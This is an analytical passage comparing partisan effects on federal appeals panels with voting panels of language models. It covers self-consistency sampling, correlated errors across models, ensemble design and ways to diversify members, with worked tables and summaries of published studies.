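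Cohen and Dehejia found that panels with more Democratic appointees publish more, and that cases likely to end in reversal are also more likely to produce a published opinion. The favoritism towards trial judges after 2000 appeared only in published cases when they analyzed published and unpublished cases separately, but it appeared in both groups when they modeled the decisions to reverse and to publish together. But the joint model assumes a particular statistical form for unobserved factors and controls less finely for differences between courts and years.

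### Different results and correct results

All these studies compare results with one another rather than with the right answer. Cohen and Dehejia say explicitly that differing reversal rates don't show that anyone decided incorrectly. Cohen likewise takes no view on whether Democratic appointees protect weaker parties too much or Republican appointees too little.

If the cases have right answers, the 27-point gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels on the contested subjects implies an average error rate of at least 13.5 percent, just as disagreement between two judges implies a minimum average error rate for the pair. But the figures don't show how the errors divide between the two kinds of panel, and whether a mixed panel is an improvement depends on that division.

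To see why, we can rank 100 hypothetical contested cases from the strongest liberal claim to the weakest. Each type of panel accepts claims down to some point in the ranking. All-Republican panels stop after 34 and all-Democratic panels after 61, with the mixed panels in between. The table shows how many cases each type gets wrong if the law supports the first 34, 45 or 61 claims. The last two columns give averages across panels. The first of these uses the shares in Cohen's data (20 percent all-Republican, 40 and 30 percent for the two mixed types, and 10 percent all-Democratic), and the second replaces every one-party panel with the nearest mixed one.

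| Claims the law supports | Three Republican | Two Republican, one Democratic | One Republican, two Democratic | Three Democratic | Current mixture | Always mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 27 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| 45 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| 61 | 27 | 22 | 11 | 0 | 17.5 | 17.6 |

If the truth lies between the parties, requiring mixed panels prevents about two errors per 100 cases. If one party's appointees are right, it makes almost no difference, because it improves one kind of panel about as much as it worsens the other. The voting data don't show which assumption is correct.

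Cross and Tiller's study comes closest to checking decisions against a correct answer, because it measures whether panels followed Supreme Court doctrine. By that measure, having a judge from the other party improved decisions. But a final court has no higher court to obey, and the Supreme Court has since abandoned the doctrine. The Supreme Court also changed its position on affirmative action, upholding a law school's race-conscious admissions in 2003 and striking down such programs at two universities in 2023.

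### Whether to require mixed panels

Tiller and Cross proposed in 1999 that courts of appeals should make sure each panel includes appointees of both political parties. Cohen describes a simple way to do this, in which the court first draws two judges at random. If they come from different parties, it draws the third from all the remaining judges. If they come from the same party, it draws the third from the other party's appointees. Congress already sets a similar requirement for federal agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, where no more than three of the five commissioners may belong to one party.

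The strongest argument for the rule is equal treatment. Two litigants with identical cases should have similar chances, but at present their chances depend on which judges they draw. On the contested subjects, the rule would shrink the gap between the most and least liberal types of panel from 27 points to 11. Litigants benefit even if nobody knows which result is correct. A mixed panel also always includes someone with a motive to point out a precedent that the majority would prefer to overlook.

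Kastellec doubts that the rule would achieve much, because control of the presidency has changed hands often enough to make most panels mixed anyway. In Cohen's data, about 70 percent are. The other 30 percent still decide thousands of cases a year, and unmixed panels are more common on courts that one party dominates.

The rule would also be hardest to apply on those courts. On a court with ten Republican appointees and two Democratic ones, each judge would normally sit on a quarter of the panels. Under the rule, each of the two Democratic appointees would have to sit on at least half.

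Cohen adds that the rule would not be neutral. One Republican appointee shifts a Democratic majority more than one Democratic appointee shifts a Republican majority, so replacing equal numbers of one-party panels would shift results in the Republican direction. But all-Republican panels were about twice as common as all-Democratic ones, so the rule would replace more of them. Given the shares and win rates above, the weaker side's overall chances would fall by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The effect could be larger on a court with a different partisan balance.

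Judge Wald objected in principle, replying to Tiller and Cross that she and her colleagues were "neither Democratic judges nor Republican judges". A rule that seats a judge as her party's representative may encourage her to behave like one, and is a sign to litigants that the court expects her to. Sunstein and Miles, who saw much merit in mixed panels, also acknowledged symbolic problems. We can't tell from the voting data how serious these problems are, because no federal court of appeals has labelled its judges this way.

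Mixing Republican and Democratic appointees on a panel also does not reduce the errors they share. To reduce those, a court would have to choose members whose mistakes on questions with known answers overlap less, and no study of appellate panels has measured that overlap.

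## Several language models or repeated runs of one

Because each run of a language model starts afresh from the prompt, one model can decide the same appeal nine times with no memory of its earlier attempts, which a judge can't do. Someone who wants nine votes from AI interpreters can run nine models once each or use *repeated sampling*, which means running one model several times on the same question and taking the most common answer. Repeated sampling needs a temperature above zero, since otherwise the runs are practically identical.

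### Noise and fixed preferences

Suppose the street vendor's ordinance is unconstitutional, and a model answers "void" in nine runs out of ten. The error in the tenth run is *noise*, a departure from the model's usual answer, and a majority of several runs will nearly always outvote it. If the model instead answers "valid" in seven runs out of ten, it has a *fixed preference* for the wrong answer, and adding runs makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

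Repeated sampling removes only the noise. *PETS* (2026), which deals with how to divide a fixed number of runs among questions, treats a vote of five or ten runs as an estimate of the majority answer the model would reach with unlimited runs, whether or not that answer is correct. A tester can therefore measure noise without an answer key. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, defines noise as the probability that a run disagrees with the model's most probable answer. He also works out how to divide a fixed number of runs between covering more questions and repeating each one when measuring it. With four times as many runs, a tester should use roughly twice as many questions and twice as many runs on each.

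A hypothetical model is right with probability 0.9 per run on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and with probability 0.3 per run on the other 20 percent.

| Runs | Easy questions right, out of 80 | Hard questions right, out of 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 6.0 | 78.0% |
| 3 | 77.8 | 4.3 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 79.3 | 3.3 | 82.6% |
| 9 | 79.9 | 2.0 | 81.9% |
| 15 | 80.0 | 1.0 | 81.0% |
| Unlimited | 80.0 | 0 | 80.0% |

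Accuracy rises and then falls as the number of runs increases. In a single run, noise makes the model miss eight of the easy questions, but it also lets the model get six of the hard ones right by luck. Voting removes both effects. After the fifth run, further voting can add less than one point on the easy questions but can still lose more than three on the hard ones.

Adding runs improves accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is correct, but a docket also contains questions where it is wrong. Chen and colleagues (2024) observed accuracy rise and then fall as runs were added, and attributed this to a mixture of easy and hard questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless repeats the common claim that accuracy improves with every additional run, with little more to gain after about 40. The guide is right that voting can help when a question has many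 possible answers, because a correct answer given in only 30 percent of runs can still win if the wrong answers scatter. But when the question is whether an ordinance is valid or void, all the wrong runs give the same answer, so the correct one needs a majority.

A designer can't find the best number of runs from the votes alone. In the example, the best number is five, but working that out requires knowing which questions the model usually gets wrong.

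### What repeated sampling achieved

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) popularized the method as *self-consistency* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They ran a model 40 times, had it write out its reasoning before each answer, and counted only the final answers. They expected correct lines of reasoning to converge on one answer and faulty ones to lead to different answers.

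In one school math problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. A single run that always picked the most probable next word subtracted only the 20 miles and put the stops 40 miles apart. Other runs reached the correct 25 miles by two different routes. On a large set of such problems, taking the most common answer from 40 runs raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten runs. Voting doesn't help when a model is only guessing, because its most common answer is no more likely to be right than any other. On the yes-or-no question of whether a coin is still heads up after a few flips, one smaller model was right 50.4 percent of the time before voting and 50.5 percent after it.

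Repeated runs help newer models less on problems like these. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), sixteen runs raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 90.1 to 93.4 percent but generated sixteen times as much text. A 3-billion version rose from 84.4 to 89.0 percent, still below the larger model's score from a single run. If the computation per word is proportional to a model's size, that single run needs about a seventh as much computation as the smaller model's sixteen. In the same paper, asking a model to choose the best of its eight answers worked less well than taking the most common one, although the difference was smaller for larger models.

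Voting can lower accuracy on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A majority vote was less likely to be right than a single run on 56.6 percent of the questions for one model and 65.7 percent for the other. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports that voting over three runs roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy on GPQA by 2.5 points. It attributes the drop to the small number of runs. But a fixed preference for wrong answers would have the same effect, and more runs would then lower accuracy further.

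Voting only on some questions would work better than always voting, if one could tell which questions to vote on. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of always choosing correctly, question by question, whether to take a vote over five runs. For two very small models, accuracy would be 9 to 74 percent higher than with constant voting, for less than a third of the computation. Their practical method, which uses only signals from one run, also saved a lot of computation but didn't improve accuracy.

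### When the runs agree on a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues found that the more a model's runs agreed, the more often the majority was right, and suggested using agreement as a measure of confidence. This measure is less reliable when the model strongly prefers wrong answers. In the worked example, where the model is right in 30 percent of runs on the hard questions, about 2.5 percent of unanimous nine-run votes would be wrong. If the model were right in only 2 percent of runs on those questions, 35 percent of unanimous votes would be wrong.

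A 2026 audit by Ding suggests that real models can be closer to the bad case. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 percent of the time even when more than 80 percent of its answers to a question agreed. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the majority's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent, which suggests that some of the agreement came from the model's preference for a position in the list.

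Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to test how much a model's fixed preference for certain answers can explain its agreement on a wrong one. The data came in batches of 50 answers to the same question. For each question, they used the model's other batches to estimate how often it was right and which wrong answers it favored, then simulated batches of independent votes with those probabilities. If the wrong answers that won the simulated votes got as large a share as those that won the real votes, a fixed preference was enough to explain the agreement.

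For three sizes of GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59 to 78 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition without answer options. The researchers then collected their own data from five models that anyone can download, with four batches of 32 answers per question. The fixed preference reproduced practically all of the agreement in this data on both tests.

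Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-4.1 makes an additional kind of shared error, because its answers were collected differently from those of the downloadable models. Ding's data came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who each wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the temperature. The downloadable models all answered under one fixed procedure. Letting the preference vary from batch to batch in the simulation more than accounted for the unexplained agreement on AIME, so that agreement may be due to the prompts. The researchers don't claim to know whether the preferences come from the training data or elsewhere.

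These doubts matter less to a panel's designer than the main result. If a fixed preference explains most of the agreement among wrong runs, adding more runs from the same prompt measures that preference more precisely but doesn't correct the errors.

### Models that reason before answering

A designer might hope that a model that reasons at length would be less prone to this. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't settle the question, because the two usually differ in training and size as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off. He ran two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, along with four other models, eight times on each of 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge, producing 74,944 answers.

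For each problem, he calculated the probability that two wrong answers would be the same. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five tests). On GPQA-Diamond, it rose from 65 to 77 percent for the smaller version. The probability also rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data when he counted only problems on which both modes had at least two wrong answers, so the increase was not just because the reasoning mode failed on different, harder problems. The comparisons are not fully independent because they involve only two versions of one model.

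Reasoning also made the model wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of its runs were right fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much as before relative to the room for improvement. On the main mathematics test, voting over eight runs added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, about a quarter of the possible gain in each case.

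Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote. An AI interpreter that writes out its reasons is likely to make fewer mistakes, but it will repeat those it does make more consistently, so checking whether its runs agree will give less warning of them.

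### Adding other models

Different models can have different preferences, so they may catch mistakes that a hundred runs of one model would repeat. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for such panels. It compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of grader, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). Each grader saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether that answer was correct.

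The table shows how well each grader agreed with human graders on three sets of questions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Questions | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

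The panel beat GPT-4 every time and cost a seventh or an eighth as much. It also reduced favoritism. Models tended to grade their own answers generously, but the panel's scores strayed less from human scores than any single grader's did. That could matter in a court where lawyers write their briefs with a model that is also on the panel.

But GPT-4 was not a member of the panel, and on this task it did worse than every member on two of the three sets. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel scored slightly higher than its own best member on two sets and slightly lower on the third.

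A panel can beat its average member much more easily than its best one. It beats the average whenever its members' mistakes partly cancel out. It beats its best member only if the others outvote that member more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Weaker members that share a common misconception will outvote it more often when it is right. Kohli's panel of nine models, for instance, did no better than its best member on any of the three tests.

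### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The fullest evidence on legal questions is the benchmark by Manrique and colleagues. It has 1,042 questions on ten areas of Colombian law, written by law students and a legal team. Of these, 305 are multiple-choice questions with four options, 682 call for a short answer and 55 for a longer analysis. The voting results come only from the multiple-choice questions. Each of the 15 models answered each question once, at zero temperature and without internet access.

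| | Multiple-choice questions right |
|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 85.6% |
| **Majority of all 15** | **84.3%** |
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Worst model (Command R) | 57.7% |

The majority vote scored almost ten points higher than the average model but lower than each of the best four. On at least 19 questions, Gemini was right and the majority was wrong. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared errors and conclude that majority voting "does not help". That is right if the best model is already known, but someone who doesn't know which it is would do better on average with the majority vote than by picking a model at random.

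At least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and the researchers infer from this that the models collectively know the answer. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people who knew no law guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7 percent of the questions. A correct answer among 15 votes is of little use without a way to identify it.

Some of the shared failures had ordinary causes. Several of the hardest questions concerned a document that the models had not received, or a ruling issued after their training ended. Supplying the missing documents would help more with these questions than adding panel members, and a real court would have the documents in its file. All 15 models missed a question about the composition of Congress whose correct option was "none", apparently because the other options were more concrete. Another question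 was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

The models also tended to agree with others of similar ability, regardless of which company built them. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because two accurate models are often both right and therefore agree.

A vote on the result does not check the reasons for it. When the models wrote their own answers, 53 percent of the legal provisions they cited supported what they said. Nearly all the rest were real provisions that did not support the answer, and 1.6 percent did not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 23 percent for the worst model to 90 percent for GPT-5.4. Five models could vote unanimously for "void" even if each cited a different wrong provision.

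### Nine votes at the same price

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would give several models and repeated runs of one model the same budget and the same legal questions. Wang and colleagues report that voting among several models did much worse than repeated sampling of one, but they did not hold the cost equal. Verga and colleagues compared their panel with single runs of one larger model.

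A calculation can at least show how the result would depend on whether the same questions are hard for every model. Suppose nine models cost the same per run, answer without seeing one another's votes, and all resemble the model in the worked example, which is right with probability 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones. In the first row below, whether a question is hard for one model is independent of whether it is hard for another. In the middle row, half of each model's hard questions are hard for every model. When there are three models, each runs three times and casts one vote for its most common answer.

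| Which questions are hard | One model, nine runs | Three models, three runs each | Nine models, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different ones for each model | 81.9% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Half of them shared | 81.9% | 88.1% | 90.2% |
| The same ones for all | 81.9% | 82.2% | 81.9% |

If the models are equally good, replacing repeated runs of one with different models does almost no harm in the worst case and helps a great deal in the best. But real models differ in quality, as the Colombian results show. If the only models available for the other eight seats are much weaker, nine runs of the strongest may be the better choice.

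### How to choose

A designer can start by running each candidate model about five times on questions like those the panel will decide, which requires no answer key. If a model's answers to the same question vary, repeated sampling will make it more predictable, and the questions on which its runs split are worth sending to a human judge. If its answers hardly vary, further runs are a waste of money.

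The same trial shows where the models' usual answers differ. On each of those questions, if there is one right answer, at least one model usually gives a wrong one, and repeated runs of that model alone would not have revealed the error. When the differences are frequent and the models seem about equally good, it makes sense to spend the budget on more models before more runs. Neither design will detect a wrong answer that all the models usually give. Using several models also requires more testing, which the price per word does not include, because each model has to be tested at the start and again whenever its developer changes it.

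The best single model would beat both designs on the Colombian questions, but identifying it took 305 questions with known answers. Even that many were too few to distinguish the models in second, third and fourth place. Only 39 of the 305 concerned constitutional law, and on 39 questions the difference between 90 and 80 percent is four answers. Contested clauses may have no answer key. A designer who has a good key and a clear winner should use the winner, and can keep the other models to flag cases in which they disagree with it. Without a key, a panel of comparable models reduces the risk of relying on a weak one. On the Colombian questions, a panel would have scored six points lower than the best model and ten points higher than the average result of choosing a model at random.

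## Making AI interpreters differ

If several models usually give the same wrong answer, adding more runs or more models will not outvote it. A designer can try to make the members err on different questions, but most ways of doing this also make some members less accurate.

### Accuracy against difference

Suppose a designer can fill a panel with either of two kinds of member. Members of the stronger kind have a competence of 0.80, and the correlation between their errors is 0.6. Members of the more varied kind have a competence of only 0.75, but the correlation is 0.1. Nine independent members would be right 98.0 percent of the time at a competence of 0.80 and 95.1 percent at 0.75. In the copying model, where the correlation is also the probability that everyone follows one signal, the two panels score

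stronger: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.980 = 87.2 percent;

more varied: 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.951 = 93.1 percent.

The table adds panels of three, and the model in which questions vary in difficulty.

| Members | Three, copying | Three, varying difficulty | Nine, copying | Nine, varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (0.80, correlation 0.6) | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.2% | 81.5% |
| More varied (0.75, correlation 0.1) | 83.4% | 81.9% | 93.1% | 88.5% |

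With three members, the choice hardly matters, because so few votes cannot cancel many errors. With nine, the varied panel is clearly more accurate under both models. Under the copying model, a panel of nine becomes more accurate despite losing five points of competence if the correlation falls from 0.6 to below about 0.39. For a panel of three, the correlation would have to fall below 0.06.

A correlation of 0.1 is optimistic, though. The lowest figure in the language model tests described so far was 0.21, and it came from small models that were right only 63 percent of the time.

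### Why models converge

More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. They measured how likely two models were to pick the same answer, adjusted for how often two independent models of that accuracy would agree. This adjusted agreement rose strongly with accuracy, and hard questions explained little of the rise.

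*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests three causes for such convergence: overlapping training data, similar post-training and a common architecture. Post-training is the stage in which a developer turns a program that continues text into an assistant, largely by rewarding the answers people prefer. If the people who rate answers for rival companies have similar tastes, the companies will reward similar answers. The paper measured shared errors but did not test their causes. In preliminary evidence from Goel and colleagues, the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the post-training explanation. They warn that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

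Models also learn from one another's output, either because a developer uses one model to write training material for another or because model-written text gets into the training data unnoticed. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. These larger models correctly answered 42 percent of the questions that the smaller models got right but that the larger models got wrong when trained on correct answers instead. Knowledge had therefore passed from the smaller models to the larger ones, and mistakes can presumably pass the same way.

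A company's name does not reveal this kind of ancestry. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, but they found that the two gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

The best-known claim about convergence is that different models give similar answers to questions without a right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to a large set of models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in describing a phone case.

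Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, since any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than they resemble a recipe. They measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8, which they treat as the original paper's main threshold for convergence. The original paper's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, but Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did. It found that models' creative answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

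Even if the hivemind is real, models that write similarly don't necessarily make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended requests, then checked which pairs of models made the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Similarity in the meaning of their answers predicted almost nothing about shared mistakes. Pairs in the most and least similar bands shared about the same number of errors beyond what chance would produce.

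A cruder measure, based on file compression, worked better. A file compressor shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two answers compressed together take hardly more space than one alone, they share many patterns. Tieman and Markou used this to measure how different two models' answers were, after correcting for how often each character appeared. The most different pairs of models had about half as many shared errors beyond chance as the least different pairs. The relationship held on all ten tests after adjusting for accuracy and meaning, but it was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. The finding is also limited to pairs, and nobody has shown that a panel chosen this way votes more accurately.

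### Different developers and training data

Using models from several companies is the simplest way to try to make a panel's members differ, though it helped Kohli's panel very little. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, two models that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the time. Other things equal, this rate was about 7 percentage points higher when the models came from the same company and about 8 points higher when they shared a base architecture. Avoiding both would therefore reduce the agreement, but most of it would remain.

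Training models on different data addresses the cause of shared errors more directly. But building a capable model from scratch costs far more than a court could spend, and leaving out half the available text to make a model distinctive would probably make it worse. Any competent interpreter of constitutional law also has to know the same leading cases, so the models' training data would still overlap.

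Software engineers once hoped that if several teams wrote the same program without consulting one another, a vote among the versions would catch each team's bugs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran each on a million more inputs.

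Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Some of these joint failures happened because programmers had made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson found in a 1990 follow-up with Susan Brilliant that versions with logically unrelated bugs could also fail together, because certain inputs exposed both bugs.

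Language models have much more in common than those students, who did not learn to program by reading one another's code. But the experiment suggests that even nine models built by nine isolated laboratories could make the same errors, because all nine would face the same awkward clauses.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller reached a more hopeful theoretical result in 1989. If teams have to use different methods, and the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another, joint failures can be rarer than they would be if the teams failed independently. This is the best argument for having interpreters use different methods as well as work separately.

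### Different sources and further training

A designer can give each member different material through *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. One member's collection might hold the debates of the founding convention, another's the dictionaries and newspapers of the period, and a third's later court decisions. A misleading document would then affect only the member who received it.

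The jury theorem with shared evidence shows how much this could help. In the earlier example, where the evidence misled in one case out of ten, a panel of nine who all read the same evidence was right 86.1 percent of the time. If each member had separate evidence of the same quality, their errors would be independent, and the panel would be right 90.1 percent of the time. The 90 percent ceiling on larger panels would also disappear.

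Legal sources are rarely interchangeable like that. An interpreter who has not seen the controlling precedent will probably get the case wrong, so it makes sense to give every member the text, the precedents and the briefs, and to vary only the supplementary material.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of texts. A court could start with one model and fine-tune one copy on opinions by originalists, who read a text as people understood it when it was adopted, and another on opinions by purposivists, who ask what a clause was meant to achieve. The copies would learn to argue differently, but they would still share the base model's mistakes about history and grammar unless the new training happened to correct them. Kohli leaves open whether specialist fine-tuning can make errors less correlated. One could test this by comparing the copies' errors on questions whose answers don't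 depend on the interpretive method.

### Different prompts

Varying the prompts takes even less effort. A designer could tell one member to reason as an originalist and another as a purposivist, or give each a persona, such as a retired trial judge or a historian. These instructions change which arguments a model writes out, and those arguments may change its verdict.

The clearest trial of varied prompts comes from mathematics. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad contest (AIMO 3), which has 50 problems of Olympiad difficulty. The system ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b up to eight times per problem and took a weighted vote. The ordinary prompt asked for step-by-step work. Three others told the model to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and recall the standard technique.

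| Prompts for the eight runs | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All ordinary | 39.3 (average of 21 trials) |
| Five ordinary, three varied | 40 |
| Three ordinary, five varied | 40 |
| Two of each kind | 38 |
| All "small cases" | 37 |
| All "work backwards" | 39 |
| All "classify" | 36 |

The table shows no visible gain from variety, but it doesn't support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety made performance worse. Each varied arrangement had a single trial, and the ordinary one ranged from 34 to 42 across its trials. Switching to a smaller model from the same family lowered the average score to 31, a much larger effect than any change of prompt. Another prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41 on its first trial and then 38 and 34, so a designer should repeat a promising trial before adopting the result.

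The study's explanation is that runs at a high temperature already err independently, so varying the prompts has nothing to improve. It cites as evidence that all 19 of its correlation estimates were negative. But these estimates cannot show whether the runs share errors, because the formula behind them estimates competence and correlation from the same few votes on one problem. Whenever some of *N* runs are right and some wrong, it gives −1/(*N* − 1). With eight runs, the result is −0.143 whether one run was right or seven were.

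Some evidence suggests that the results in law would be equally disappointing. When Kohli reworded his panel's prompt, its errors remained just as correlated, although he did not test personas. Posner and Saran rewrote GPT-4o's instructions but could not get it to decide more like a human judge. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably makes open-ended answers more varied, but they measured similarity of meaning, which hardly predicted shared errors in Tieman and Markou's data.

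Law also differs from Olympiad mathematics in ways that could make prompts matter more. The four mathematical strategies all lead to one answer, and a model running at a high temperature may try several of them unprompted. A model asked about a constitution may never consider how readers in 1791 used a word unless the prompt tells it to. Olympiad answers are also numbers, so wrong ones tend to differ from one another. When the only possible answers are that a law is valid or void, all wrong answers are the same, so there is more to gain from reducing shared error.

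Niimi (2025), in *Stable LLM Ensemble*, reports a better result on an easier task. Five runs of a small Llama model guessed the star ratings of 1,000 restaurant reviews, each after seeing a different worked example, and the panel took the median guess. With examples chosen from different clusters of reviews and a temperature of 1.5, the panel was right 76.2 percent of the time, compared with 61.0 percent for its average member and 75.6 percent for its best. With the same examples at a temperature of 0.8, the panel was right 71.4 percent of the time, below its best member's 73.5 percent. Every panel used varied examples, so the experiment can't show that varying them works better than giving all five runs the same good one.

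### Choosing members by their errors

A designer with an answer key can look for models that already complement one another instead of trying to create differences. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, started with the most accurate of 12 models, then repeatedly added the model whose answers, combined with those of the models already chosen, most reduced uncertainty about the correct answer. The questions came from a medical exam and were rewritten as yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed answer was right.

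They compared this with a common rule that rewards accuracy but penalizes agreement with models already chosen. The table shows the order in which each method filled five seats in one trial. A dash means the method left that model out.

| Model | Accuracy | Order when chosen for added information | Order when agreement is penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 83.1% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.2% | 2 | – |
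| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 3 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 76.3% | 4 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.9% | 5 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.7% | – | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66.8% | – | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 66.0% | – | 2 |

Two good models agree mostly because both are right, so penalizing agreement excludes good models. The second rule's error rate levelled off at around 17.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for simply choosing the five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, and 16.3 percent for the first method.

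That gain is small for the work involved. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 16.9 percent of the time, so adding four models prevented roughly one error in 160 questions. Turkmen and colleagues also combined the votes by looking up which answer had usually been correct for each pattern of votes in about 6,700 practice questions, rather than by simple majority. Five yes-or-no votes can form 32 patterns, but twelve can form 4,096, many of which never occurred in the practice questions, and the panel of all 12 did worse. No constitutional court has thousands of contested questions with agreed answers from which to build such a lookup.

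They also calculated how far a larger panel could go. In their model, each member has a hidden score for every question, made up partly of a component common to all members and partly of its own noise, and it errs when the score falls below a threshold. If each member has competence α and the correlation between any two members' hidden scores is ρ, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

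where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The hidden scores of the 12 models had an average correlation of 0.55. With a competence of 0.80, the formula then gives a minimum error rate of about 13 percent. At a correlation of 0.3, the minimum would be about 6 percent. (These correlations are higher than those between the errors themselves, so they aren't comparable with Kohli's.)

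Tieman and Markou's compression measure could help a designer screen out near-duplicate models when there is no answer key, since it needs only samples of each model's writing. The designer would still have to check that the remaining models were competent.

### Human members

People learn law differently from language models, so a human judge may be right where every model is wrong. Kohli lists human-AI panels as an open possibility, but the evidence on mixed human panels can't establish how well human-AI panels would work.

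The number of human seats matters. On a yes-or-no question, one human judge sitting with eight models decides the result only if the models split four to four. If all eight make the same mistake, they outvote her, even though correcting shared mistakes is the main reason for including her. She needs either more human colleagues or the power to send a case for further review.

### Different errors and different methods

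Voting can cancel errors when panel members are trying to answer the same question. If they use different methods of interpretation, some of their disagreements are not errors, and voting on those only counts how many members use each method.

Suppose the original meaning and the present meaning of a clause lead to opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. On a panel of five, three members look for the present meaning and two for the original one. Each applies its method correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority then gives the present-meaning answer 78 percent of the time. The three present-meaning members alone would give it 97 percent of the time, so by that standard the other two make the panel worse. By the standard of original meaning, the panel of five is right 22 percent of the time. Replacing one present-meaning member with an originalist swaps the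 78 and 22 percent figures.

When both methods lead to the same answer, the mixture does no such harm, because all five members are looking for that answer and the majority finds it 99 percent of the time. The mixture may even help, because an originalist and a purposivist rely on different materials, so they may make different mistakes, as Littlewood and Miller's result suggests.

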